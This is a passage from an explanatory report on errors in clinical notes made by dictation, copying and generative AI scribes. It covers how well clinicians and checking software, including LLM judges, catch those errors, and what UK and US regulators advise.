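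Stanciuc describes further cases. A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told the opposite of the result. This is the same kind of error as a missing "no" in a dictated report. Another summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication. The article also mentions a Prozac error that closely resembles the one Dawood described a year earlier, so it may not be a separate case.

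The 44 accounts can't show how common such errors are, because people chose whether to send them in. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes' summaries are more or less accurate than clinicians' own notes.

Its poll suggests a limit to relying on patients to check notes. Of the 2,795 respondents who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% weren't aware of a scribe being used. Many of those appointments presumably didn't involve one, but a patient who doesn't know that software drafted the note has less reason to read it closely.

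### Where errors can go after signing

Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, point out that once a doctor has signed a note, it may be copied into later notes, summarised in referrals, and used for billing codes, disease registries and other AI tools. If a scribe leaves out a patient's breathlessness, the next clinician may not know it was discussed. If it gets a dose wrong, the next medication list may repeat the mistake. Sorin and Klang present this as a reason for research and give no data on how often it happens.

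Scribes that read the patient's record could make the problem worse. In the invented hospital stay, doctors copied "Apixaban on hold" into Ruth's notes after she had restarted the drug. A scribe with access to those notes might include the line in its next draft, even if nobody mentioned apixaban that day. Meijer and de Jong want to give their scribe more of the record because they find that doing so improves the notes. More access could both improve the notes and carry outdated lines forward.

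Fortune (2025) describes an error in England by an AI tool that processed medical documents rather than recording consultations. The tool produced an entry that falsely listed a man as having chest pain, probable angina and type 2 diabetes, and the false diagnosis led to an invitation to diabetic screening. The entry gave the source as "Health Hospital", on Care Road in "Health City". That address should have made any reader suspicious, but the entry still reached his record. Most errors from generative scribes are much less obvious.

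### Dictation, copying and scribes compared

A reader can find most dictation errors and many errors in scribes' drafts by listening to the recording, but scribes' drafts take much more listening. A dictated summary may last two minutes, and nearly every word should appear in the note. A scribe's recording lasts as long as the visit, and the reader also has to judge which parts mattered. The day's recording may not help at all with checking copied text.

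| Source of the error | Typical error | Clues in the note | What a reader needs to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictation | A wrong word that sounds similar, such as "hypothyroidism" for "hyperthyroidism" | Sometimes an odd phrase or a contradiction, often nothing | The dictation, or results that show which is right |
| Dictation | A missing word, such as "no" | Usually nothing | The dictation, the scan or a clear memory of the case |
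| Copying | A statement that used to be true | Identical wording in older notes, which may look like confirmation | Current orders and results, or the patient |
| Copying | A statement that was wrong from the start | Usually nothing, and older notes may agree with it | The original evidence, or the patient |
| Generative scribe | An omission | Usually nothing | The full conversation, and a judgement about what mattered |
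| Generative scribe | A hallucination | Sometimes a statement that doesn't suit the visit, such as an examination by telephone | The full conversation, or a clear memory of it |
| Generative scribe | A wrong inference, such as a planned test recorded as done | Sometimes a conflict with the plan | The full conversation, or the orders and results |
| Generative scribe with an interpreter | A false statement that matches what the clinician remembers | Usually nothing | The recording, and somebody who understands both languages |

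## Whether clinicians catch errors in AI drafts

Hospitals that use generative scribes rely on clinicians to read and correct each draft before they sign it. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, point out that this works only if clinicians review the drafts and can find the errors. They conclude that there is no published evidence on either condition. That is slightly too strong, because some evidence bears on both, but most of it is indirect.

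Suppose an AI scribe's draft of Ruth's visit leaves out her nosebleeds and wrongly records that she agreed to stop taking ibuprofen. Her doctor might sign it without reading it, or read every line and still miss both errors. Either way, the next doctor would find the same note.

### Twenty physicians and four faulty replies

The closest experiment used replies to patients' messages. Biro, who also led one of the scribe tests described earlier, published it with colleagues in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington each handled 18 messages from fictitious patients. Every message came with an AI-drafted reply that the physician could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors.

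Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft misspelled a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth offered general advice about stomach viruses for a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

According to epocrates, between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. Five caught the ketoacidosis. The average physician missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four.

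Some of the physicians who missed an error had edited the draft. For each faulty draft, between seven and nine physicians sent the text unchanged, but at least 13 left the error in. At least four physicians per draft must therefore have changed something else without correcting the error.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. The researchers suggested that the physicians had become less watchful because most of the drafts were fine. That is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it because all 20 physicians handled the same mix of good and faulty drafts. They all had drafts, so we don't know how many would have missed the ketoacidosis if they had written the replies themselves.

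Physicians may also take less care with fictitious patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the AI drafts and had to edit nearly all of those. This suggests that they don't approve drafts automatically. But a doctor can reject a draft because it is too long or sounds wrong, and the review doesn't show how many clinical errors got through.

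Errors could be either easier or harder to catch in replies to messages than in visit notes. A doctor answering a message can compare the draft with the patient's own words on the screen, while a doctor checking a visit note usually has to rely on memory. But three of the four errors required medical knowledge or judgement to spot, such as recognising ketoacidosis from a description. To correct the statement that Ruth agreed to stop taking ibuprofen, her doctor needs only to remember that she refused.

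### Notes with known errors

As of early December 2026, researchers appear not to have published any experiment in which they planted errors in scribes' notes and asked the clinicians who had seen the patients to find them. Raka and colleagues have so far only proposed a similar exercise for medical training. A student would see a simulated patient while a scribe recorded the visit, then correct a note with planted errors, and a teacher would measure how many the student found. Students would also estimate their own success, so that they learn how much they miss.

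The closest evidence comes from AI summaries of existing medical text. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, report a preliminary study of 75 reviews in which clinicians had the source text beside the summary. Clinicians who worked without software help found 50.4% of the omissions. They presumably hadn't met the patients, so they couldn't rely on memory as a signing doctor can, but they could check anything they doubted against the source text.

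Some of those misses may have been differences of opinion. For *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians separately reviewed 250 possible omissions from 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays. At least one clinician considered 141 of the omissions clinically meaningful, but both did so for only 71, about half. A doctor who signs a note with a similar omission may have noticed it and decided the detail didn't matter.

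### How much clinicians edit

Routine use produces plenty of data on how much clinicians change, which is easier to measure than how many errors they catch.

| Source | Who supplied the figures | How much clinicians edited |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | The scribe's vendor, for 960 notes | Median of 9.0% of words changed; 14.9% of notes unedited |
| Harvey and colleagues | Clinicians, for 494 of their own notes | 83.6% of notes needed edits to less than a quarter of the text; 21.1% needed none |
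| *Ambient AI in primary care* | 141 UK general practitioners who used a scribe | 41% corrected nearly all documentation; 16% corrected a tenth of it or less |

The second row comes from a three-month trial in Hawaii (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*). Its 79 clinicians produced more than 25,600 notes and were supposed to check each one for inaccuracies before filing it. The researchers relied on the clinicians' own reports, so a clinician who overlooked a mistake would have reported the note as good.

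The British survey, *Ambient AI in primary care*, also covers only errors that doctors noticed. In it, 44% of the 141 users said they found errors in 10% to 30% of their documentation, and 57% said they corrected errors often or almost always. Just over half considered the errors insignificant or minor, while 14% thought the errors had significant or critical implications. The doctors were early adopters who chose to answer, so they may have been more enthusiastic than most, and perhaps more careful.

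A low edit rate can mean that the drafts were good or that nobody checked them. Taylor and colleagues found that 143 of 960 notes went into the record unchanged. Those drafts may have needed no changes, since physicians in the same pilot found nothing of concern in 68% of the drafts they rated. But if physicians hadn't read the 143 notes, and the notes were typical of the pilot, about 46 of them would have contained something the physician would have objected to, though usually something fairly minor.

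A high edit rate is just as ambiguous. The ear, nose and throat doctors in Taylor's pilot gave all 26 drafts they rated a perfect score, so they saw no error that posed a risk. Yet in the 21 notes for which the vendor had data, they changed a median of 34.4% of the words. Family doctors changed 8.3%, although they found problems in some of their drafts. The ratings and the edits came from partly different notes, and three doctors are a small group. Even so, it's hard to believe that the heavy editing was mainly to correct errors.

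Much of the editing that clinicians do to AI drafts is probably a matter of taste. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) separates edits that most clinicians would make to an AI-written hospital summary, such as adding a specialist's advice that the draft left out, from those that reflect one person's preferences, such as rewording a sentence or including a detail that others would leave out. A vendor's edit rate counts both kinds, along with any new text that a doctor adds about the plan. If Ruth's doctor rewrote three sentences about her knee but missed the error "agreed to stop ibuprofen", his edit rate would still suggest that he had checked the draft carefully.

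Where clinicians edit also doesn't show whether they catch errors. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians mostly shortened and reorganised drafts. They cut most from the patient's history and from the assessment and plan, and changed the physical examination and test results much less. The researchers thought the fixed structure of those last two sections left little to rewrite. But Fox and colleagues found scribes describing physical examination findings from telephone calls, so clinicians can't safely skim that section.

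The same paper found that editing varied more between individual clinicians than between specialties, with one group that edited heavily and a small group that changed very little. In Taylor's pilot, physicians' average share of words edited ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The accuracy of the drafts can't have varied that much between doctors, so most of the spread must come from the doctors themselves. Some of the doctors who edited least may be excellent readers with low standards for style, while others may hardly read their notes at all.

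Doctors may also edit less as they get used to a scribe. The Californian and Hawaiian figures are averages over pilots of two and three months, so they can't show whether that happened. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking the shares of heavily edited and unedited notes over time, because a change could be an early sign that doctors are becoming less vigilant. It could also mean that the vendor has improved the product, so a hospital would have to check some notes independently to tell which.

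### Trust in a tool that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in software that advises doctors. The review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) considers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues to be the clearest measurement of it in medicine.

Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. They could see a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from a new AI system but which the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

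| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could see the image, so they had the evidence they needed to disagree with a wrong suggestion. Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong.

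Rating a mammogram requires judgement, however, and an unsure radiologist may reasonably give weight to a second opinion. Ruth's doctor has no such reason to defer to a scribe about whether Ruth agreed with him. The review also raises the possibility that language models worsen automation bias, because fluent, confident text seems more reliable than it is. None of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

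*Editing with AI* (2025) comes closer to the task of reviewing a draft. Nine ophthalmologists answered patients' questions, taking an average of 28 seconds to edit an AI-drafted answer and 52 seconds to write their own. The researchers also saw signs of automation bias. One doctor complained of "a maze of information in the AI answers", which made problems harder to find. The time saved is a benefit if the doctors only typed less, but they may also have spent less time thinking about the question.

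Errors are rarer in scribes' notes than in these experiments. In Taylor's pilot, 5.3% of drafts had an error that the physician thought posed a serious risk, so a doctor who saw 20 patients a day would get about one such draft daily. In a commentary on the pilot, Bala (2026) argues that people stop checking when errors are this rare. If so, doctors in a clinic may catch a smaller share of errors than Biro's physicians did, since four of those physicians' 18 drafts were faulty. But nobody has compared the same reviewers at different error rates in scribes' notes, and doctors who use scribes may have learned from earlier mistakes what to look for.

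### Why gaps are harder to see

A doctor can catch a false statement by recognising that it is wrong, but to catch an omission he has to recall something that isn't on the page. Ruth's doctor might remember their disagreement when he reads the sentence about ibuprofen, and correct the sentence. Nothing in the draft would remind him of the two nosebleeds she mentioned on her way out.

Hossain and colleagues similarly expect automation bias to make missing information even harder to notice than visible mistakes. They add that searching for gaps brings back some of the work the scribe was supposed to remove. To be sure nothing was missing, a doctor would have to go through the whole visit again in his head, which is much of what he did when he wrote the note himself.

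The measurements don't clearly show that clinicians have more trouble catching omissions than factual errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) points out that the physicians in Biro's message experiment caught both about equally often, and infers that special difficulty with omissions is a weakness of software reviewers, not of reviewers in general. But the experiment had only four faulty drafts, and the physicians could find what was missing by rereading the patient's message. It therefore didn't test reliance on memory, the main reason to expect trouble with omissions in visit notes.

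Doctors can evidently notice some gaps, even hours after a visit, since physicians in Taylor's pilot reported omissions more often than any other error. But a questionnaire item had prompted them to consider whether the draft left out anything they would have included. Answering it makes a doctor think back over the visit, whereas the ordinary signing screen just shows a finished note. Nobody compared the drafts with recordings, so the number of omissions the physicians missed is unknown.

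Memory also fades quickly in a busy clinic. The physicians in the pilot typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit, but they rated a quarter of the drafts more than 21 hours after it. Taylor and colleagues thought the usual same-day review would limit the problem. That may be optimistic for a doctor who sees many similar patients in between. Among the British scribe users, 92 of 141 saw at least 26 patients a day. Any of them who left all their notes until evening would have to remember which of several patients with sore knees had mentioned nosebleeds.

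Doctors should find a note easier to check if they sign it right after the visit, and AI scribes make this possible because the draft is ready within a minute or so. No study seems to have measured how many more errors doctors catch when they sign right away.

### What a clinician who was there can catch

Unlike a transcriptionist, the doctor who signs the note was present at the visit, so he can recognise errors that a recording would not reveal. If the draft describes an examination of the patient's left knee, he may remember that he examined the right one, even if nobody said "right" aloud.

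Doctors may read a scribe's wording more critically than their own dictation because they didn't compose the sentences, so an odd word or unfamiliar claim may stand out. But they still know what they expect the note to contain, and may read "chest pain" as "no chest pain". Raka and colleagues suspect that doctors are in a weaker position overall when reviewing a note than when writing one, since writing forces them to decide what matters, while a fluent draft is easy to accept quickly.

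In the Hawaiian trial, the clinicians who used the scribe most finished their notes sooner rather than using the time saved for a second reading. They spent 5.6 minutes on notes per appointment, down from 7.1, although their notes became 7% longer, at about 6,100 characters, or roughly 1,000 words. At that length, 5.6 minutes is enough to read a note through once and make some changes, but it leaves little time to think about what might be missing. Some of the text was probably familiar or imported from elsewhere in the record, which would make checking quicker.

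The most encouraging evidence comes from *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (2026), a study at Yale's medical school. After a simulated visit, 47 first-year students each wrote a note, then received an AI scribe's version and wrote a second note using whatever they liked from it. Trained raters who didn't know which note was which gave the students' first and second notes similar scores on nine of ten elements. More than half of the students said the scribe's note left out important details, so they had noticed gaps and mostly hadn't carried them into their second notes.

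The tenth element was the chief complaint, the short statement of why the patient came. Raters expected it to include how long the symptoms had lasted, but only eight of the 47 AI notes gave the duration there. The number of students with a fully acceptable chief complaint fell from 21 to 16 after they saw the scribe's version. Most likely, some of them preferred its shorter wording and dropped a detail they had already written down. The drop was small enough that it could be due to chance, and the missing detail may have appeared elsewhere in the note.

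The researchers think the order of work may have helped the students catch errors, because they had to form their own view of the visit before they saw the scribe's draft. In a clinic, the doctor sees the draft first. A doctor who wrote a full note before opening the draft would probably catch more omissions, but would also lose most of the time the scribe saves.

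## Software that checks notes for errors

Software checks every note in the same way, whereas a doctor may read the last note of the day less carefully than the first. Hospitals could use it to flag the passages most likely to be wrong. Hodgson's second experiment showed that ordinary spell-checkers are little help. A useful checker has to recognise when a correctly spelled word is wrong in context.

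### Words that don't belong together

Zhou gives an example from her federally funded project on dictated notes, which ran from 2015 to 2019. The dictation software transcribed "There is no facial hypomimia" as "There is no facial Miami". Hypomimia is the reduced facial expression common in Parkinson's disease.

A checker can catch this error by counting how often two words share a sentence in older notes. Suppose an archive contains a million sentences, with "facial" in 20,000 of them and "Miami" in 500. If the words had nothing to do with each other, they would share about 10 sentences by chance (20,000 × 500 ÷ 1,000,000). The checker divides the number they really share by that figure and flags pairs with a low ratio. All the counts in this table are invented:

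| Pair of words | Shared sentences expected by chance | Shared sentences found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "facial" and "Miami" | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| "facial" and "hypomimia" | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| "no" and "obstruction" | 1,200 | 4,000 | 3.3 |

The checker would flag "facial Miami" and accept "facial hypomimia". It would also accept "no distal biliary obstruction" when the doctor had dictated the opposite, because doctors often write that phrase. It would likewise accept a wrong "left", "right", "one" or "none", because these words fit almost any radiology report. Vosshenrich and colleagues found that senior radiologists added or deleted each of these words about once every 9 to 14 Basel reports.

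In *A Hybrid Approach to Improving Automatic Speech Recognition Via NLP*, Voll (2007) combined several kinds of check on radiology reports. The combination found 22% more of the errors than the best single check, and its flags were 6% more likely to be right. Combining checks helps because each one can catch errors that the others miss.

Some checkers also use fixed rules, which can flag a mention of a prostate in a woman's report, or a report on the left knee when the doctor ordered a scan of the right. Rules about sides catch errors that word statistics miss, but they also produce many false alarms, because a report on one knee can correctly mention the other. The review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a commercial tool that flagged 898 reports for confusing left and right; 64% of those flags were wrong. A newer system based on generative AI judged 97.4%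 of the cases correctly. That comparison seems to cover only reports the old tool had flagged, so it doesn't show how many errors both tools would miss.

### How false alarms add up

Zhou's team trained its best detector on 137,247 office notes. The detector learned which sequences of four words are usual and flagged sentences that contained unlikely ones. The researchers tested it on 598 sentences from dictated notes, 293 of which contained an error, and measured three things:

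- *Precision* is the share of flagged sentences that really contain an error. It was 72%.
- *Recall* is the share of sentences with an error that the software flags. It was 93%.
- *F1* combines the two into one score, by dividing twice their product by their sum. It was 81%.

The detector's 93% recall is impressive, but nearly half the test sentences contained an error, a far higher share than in a signed note. The table applies the detector to 125 invented notes of 40 sentences each, assuming it flags the same share of correct sentences as in the test. The test counts are calculated from the published percentages.

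| | Zhou's test | Invented notes |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 598 | 5,000 |
| Sentences with an error | 293 | 100 |
| Errors flagged | 272 | 93 |
| False alarms | 106 | about 1,700 |
| Precision | 72% | 5% |
| F1 | 81% | 10% |

The detector performs no worse in the second column, but there are far more correct sentences for it to flag by mistake. A doctor would see about 14 flags per note. At ten seconds per flag, checking the whole set would take five hours to find 93 errors. Few doctors would keep reading the flags, and Zhou warned that false alarms could add to alert fatigue, the habit of ignoring warnings because most are wrong.

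The detector would do better on unedited drafts, which averaged about 38 errors each in the study of 217 notes. It could save a transcriptionist some searching, but it would be much less useful as a last check before signing, when errors are rare.

Zhou's team also tried to catch words that made sense in their sentence but were wrong for the patient. In one note about a patient with bipolar disorder, "She is on lithium" had become "She is on lasix", a drug that removes excess fluid. Software that compared each word with the subject of the whole note reached an F1 of only 24%.

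### Language models as proofreaders

A language model can use much more context than four words. It also needs no special training, since the user can describe the errors in ordinary English. *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, for example, told the models to look for words that speech recognition might have confused, wrong units, and conclusions that didn't match the findings.

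Early results suggested that language models could find errors about as well as radiologists. According to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, GPT-4 found 82.7% of the errors that researchers had planted in 200 reports. Senior radiologists found 89.3%, and less senior ones found 80.0%. GPT-4 took 3.5 seconds per report, while the fastest human reader took 25.1.

But tests that use planted errors have the same problem as Zhou's test sentences, because they contain errors far more often than real reports do. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (2026) cites a test of GPT-4 on 10,000 real reports in which only 6% of the model's flags were correct, or about 15 false alarms for each true error.

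The 2026 paper tested a way to reduce the false alarms on 1,000 real reports with no planted errors. When OpenAI's o3 model checked each report in one step, it flagged 12 reports correctly and 179 wrongly. A second version split the check into three steps. A small model removed headings and other distractions, o3 listed possible errors, and o3 then reconsidered each one in a separate step. This version flagged 14 reports correctly and 74 wrongly.

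Even with that improvement, a radiologist would have to look at about six flagged reports to find one error. Checking 1,000 reports cost $5.57 in model fees, while a radiologist who spent a minute on each of the 88 flagged reports would cost about $417. In many of the remaining false alarms, the model had flagged acceptable wording. Reviewers also counted a flag as a false alarm if they would have needed the scan to confirm the error, so the true precision may be somewhat higher.

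The study doesn't show how many errors the models missed, because the reviewers checked only the flagged reports. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Precision fell from 16% to 8% when the researchers replaced o3 with the smaller o4-mini.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to require two models to agree. The Radiological Society of North America's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports* describes a test on 55,339 real chest X-ray reports. GPT-4 and a version of Llama 3 that the researchers had trained for the task both flagged 606 of them. Two radiologists then reviewed 200 flagged reports. Both confirmed the error in 99, a precision of about 50%, and at least one did in 163, a precision of about 82%. Requiring agreement probably lowers recall, since an error that only one model detects goes unflagged.

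The largest test in routine use took place at a hospital in Wuhan. *RadCLARE* (Pan, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes the checker, which combines a small language model with rules about sex, age, side of the body and type of scan. When a radiologist submits a report, the software checks it within seconds and shows a pop-up if it finds an error. In the year before the hospital introduced the software, 4.19% of 571,264 reports contained an error. Over the next 16 months, 0.85% of 873,030 reports did.

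Nearly all of that fall was in spelling errors, which in Chinese include confusions between words that sound alike. In one example, "left lung upper lobe" had become "left lung business". Errors of side also fell, but from only 0.06% of reports to 0.02%. With 1.4 million reports, the software probably counted the errors, and if so, both rates leave out any errors it can't detect. There was no comparison group, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed to the fall.

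In a sample of 1,000 earlier reports, the checker caught 86.4% of errors (recall), and 88.3% of its flags were correct (precision). The sample contained 506 errors, so it is unlikely to have been random. At the reports' error rate of 4.19%, about 42 of 1,000 would contain an error. If the checker kept the same recall at that rate and wrongly flagged the same share of correct reports, about a quarter of its flags would be correct. Radiologists may tolerate that many false alarms when they can dismiss a pop-up quickly, and 44 of the 46 surveyed were satisfied with the software.

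### Comparing a draft with the transcript

Software that checks only the finished note can't tell, for example, whether a patient agreed to stop taking ibuprofen. With a generative scribe, a second language model can compare the draft with the transcript of the visit. Developers call this second model an "LLM judge", and it should at least be able to find statements that the transcript doesn't support.

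In a paper published in August 2026 alongside their audit of three scribes, Fox and colleagues tested whether these judges also notice missing facts. They needed notes with known errors. They couldn't use notes that clinicians had written for public research collections as an answer key, because each of the 98 they checked differed from its transcript in some important way.

The researchers therefore had models list the facts in each transcript and repair the note until it matched the list. They then made copies of the repaired notes and put one error in each. The main test used copies from 112 consultations, 293 with a fact removed and 202 with a statement added or altered. Of 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact, 55 failed, mostly because the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally.

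The team tested eight versions of a judge, all using the same GPT model. Some checked only whether the note was true to the transcript, while others also looked for missing information. Some answered yes or no and others gave a score out of ten, and each version judged a note either once or eight times.

In the easier test, each judge assessed a faulty note and its correct counterpart, and the researchers measured how often the judge rated the faulty one lower. Guessing would give 50%. The eight versions scored between 79% and 94% for added or altered statements and between 50% and 63% for omissions.

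A hospital has no correct version of a note to compare it with, so a judge also has to decide whether to flag a note on its own. None of the eight versions could do this usefully for omissions. The version that flagged notes most often flagged 42% of those with an omission, but also 32% of complete notes. Two versions tested with a Gemini model were also worse at detecting omissions than false statements, although one of them flagged about a fifth of the notes with omissions and few complete ones.

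Different instructions helped only a little. The researchers' company used a judge in its product whose instructions said that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line didn't help. Telling the judge to report omissions raised the share of notes with omissions that it flagged from 13% to 26%, but it still flagged 12% of complete notes. Software that rewrote the instructions automatically didn't produce a usable judge at the same settings either.

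Fox and colleagues think the judges fail because an omission leaves no text for the model to examine. The model can search the transcript for support for a statement in the note, but to detect that Ruth's nosebleeds are missing, it first has to come up with nosebleeds as something to look for.

The method that worked was to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The researchers built a system that makes the list without seeing the note, grades each fact by importance, checks the facts individually and flags the note if a critical fact is missing. They also found that one of the automatically written instructions, under which the model made such a list itself, worked once the model could reason at greater length before answering.

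| Method | Faulty note rated lower, omissions | Faulty note rated lower, false statements | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge with a score | 63% | 94% | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Best ordinary yes-or-no judge | 59% | 87% | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| System that checks each fact | 80% | 66% | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single instruction to list and check, with room to reason | 67% | 98% | 36.9% | 6.2% |

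Giving an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asking for one overall score produced about a third of the improvement. The rest came from requiring a separate verdict on each fact, probably because one missing fact among nearly 40 barely changes an overall impression.

The single instruction found more omissions and cost about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the system that checks each fact. But it returned only a score, so the doctor would have to reread the note without knowing what to look for. The more expensive system identified the missing fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, so the doctor could check it in seconds. However, it was poor at detecting false statements and would need an ordinary judge alongside it.

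Even the better method failed to flag almost two-thirds of the notes with an omission, and 41% of those that left out a critical fact. Both methods nearly always failed when a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note. The fact-checking system flagged none of 57 such notes, and the single instruction flagged four. Some of those misses may matter little, since a doctor who reads the whole note could still find the fact.

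Performance changed a great deal on notes from commercial scribes. The team tested 261 notes from its audit, 87 in which the audit's verification panel had confirmed an omission and 174 that the panel had cleared. The single instruction flagged 85% of the notes with omissions but also 44% of the cleared notes. With a stricter cut-off, it flagged 32% of the notes with omissions and 5% of the cleared notes. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been genuine omissions, because the panel was strict about confirming them. A hospital would have to set the cut-off using its own notes, after someone had checked them.

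The fact-checking system may have had an advantage in the main test because the researchers built the answer key in much the same way the system works, by listing facts from transcripts. A physician on the team reviewed ten notes on which the system and an ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the system's verdict every time. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and the physician had helped design the study. No outside clinician has checked whether the omissions in the test would matter in practice.

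### What a transcript can't show

A checker that compares a note with a transcript can't detect an error that is already in the transcript. If speech recognition turns Ruth's "disagreed" into "did agree", the scribe will write that she agreed and the checker will rate the sentence as well supported. Drug names are a particular risk. Atiku and colleagues report that software almost never transcribed "metoprolol succinate", a heart drug, correctly. Fox's team treated the transcripts as correct, so their results don't include transcription errors.

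The checker also misses anything nobody said aloud, such as the spot on her knee that Ruth points to. If the doctor examines the knee in silence and adds his findings to the note, the checker may wrongly flag them as invented.

Facts that appear only in the older record cause a similar problem. If nobody mentions Ruth's apixaban during the visit, a checker with only the transcript cannot tell that the note should include it. It may also wrongly flag a dose that the scribe correctly took from her medication list.

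Giving the checker more sources should help with some of these errors. The generative system that checks for left-right errors improved from 97.4% to 98.3% when it could also examine the scan. A second speech recogniser could check the transcript against a recording, though it might mishear the same word as the first. Older notes are riskier, because a checker that finds the copied line "Apixaban on hold" in three of them may treat an outdated statement as well supported.

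### Whether a checker makes readers careless

A checker can improve the notes only if doctors act on its flags and keep reading the rest of the text. Suppose, for illustration, that a doctor working alone finds 50 of 100 errors. With a checker that flags 37 of the 100, he corrects all 37. If he still finds half of the other 63, the total rises to about 68. But if he trusts the checker and finds only a fifth of the other 63, the total is about 50, the same as without the checker.

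There is some evidence that when software marks possible errors, readers miss more of the errors it leaves unmarked. In an older experiment, ordinary dictation software underlined the words it rated least likely to be correct. People found more of the underlined errors than they did in plain text but fewer of the others, and they did no better overall. They weren't doctors checking clinical notes. The underlining was also often wrong, so a more accurate checker might have helped them.

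No published study appears to have measured this effect in doctors reviewing dictated notes or scribes' drafts. The Wuhan results suggest that radiologists corrected many of the errors the software flagged, but they do not show whether the radiologists read the rest of their reports less carefully. Of the 46 radiologists surveyed there, 42 said the checker reduced stress. That may be because it caught their typing errors, or because they no longer felt they had to check so carefully themselves.

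## Oversight of generative scribes in the light of the earlier record

Both doctors and checking software miss errors in AI drafts, so hospitals have to decide which further safeguards are worth paying for. Official guidance leaves much of that decision to them and relies most on review by the signing clinician.

### What authorities require or advise

England has some of the most detailed guidance. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the user responsible for accuracy (reported in Digital Health, *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes*, 2 April 2026). Clinicians must check every note soon enough for the review to be meaningful, and correct errors before the text enters the record. If a scribe has translated a consultation, someone who understands the language may also need to check it.

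NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* says hospitals should ask suppliers for a clinical safety case and for evidence of how often the product makes errors or leaves things out, including tests by clinicians. Hospitals should then keep auditing their notes, using data they collect independently of the manufacturer. Hospitals define their own measures of accuracy, so two suppliers could submit error rates that aren't comparable.

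NHS England also keeps a list of suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves. According to a notice on Find a Tender, the UK government's procurement site, officials make only "preliminary completion checks" on what suppliers submit. Ontario went further and tested scribes on simulated conversations, but evaluators found inaccuracies in notes from most of the products it approved.

In July 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, settled the disputed question of whether AI scribes are medical devices. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe that only transcribes or summarises a conversation for a clinician to review is not a medical device. A scribe that suggests diagnoses is a medical device, and so is a product that files notes and orders tests without review. The earlier position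 was stricter. Sinclair McAusland's *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare* described it as treating scribes as devices if they produced summaries for a medical purpose.

The clinician's review is supposed to catch errors, and it is also part of the reason most scribes fall outside the rules for devices. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that this puts responsibility on individual clinicians and hospitals, and that similar products could face different rules depending on how companies market them. One of the MHRA's own examples supports the second objection, since an ordinary summarising scribe becomes a device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

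The MHRA's chief executive co-signed NHS England's letter to hospital boards, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), on the day the MHRA published its guidance. According to the letter, boards should make sure that staff receive training, that the hospital considers the risk of automation bias, and that contracts let the hospital audit the supplier and respond to problems, including when the supplier updates its AI model.

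American rules are looser. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) write in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that it is unclear who should set the rules, validate the models and pay when something goes wrong. The most relevant advice comes from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that includes clinicians and industry. Their *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and whether they will validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. It also encourages hospitals to report safety problems confidentially to an independent body. The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification.

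Under the same advice, hospitals should check tools that inform clinical decisions more often, while those that help with documentation "can be checked periodically". Sharron Juno's death shows the weakness of that distinction, because the wrong insulin dose began as a documentation error and became an order within a day.

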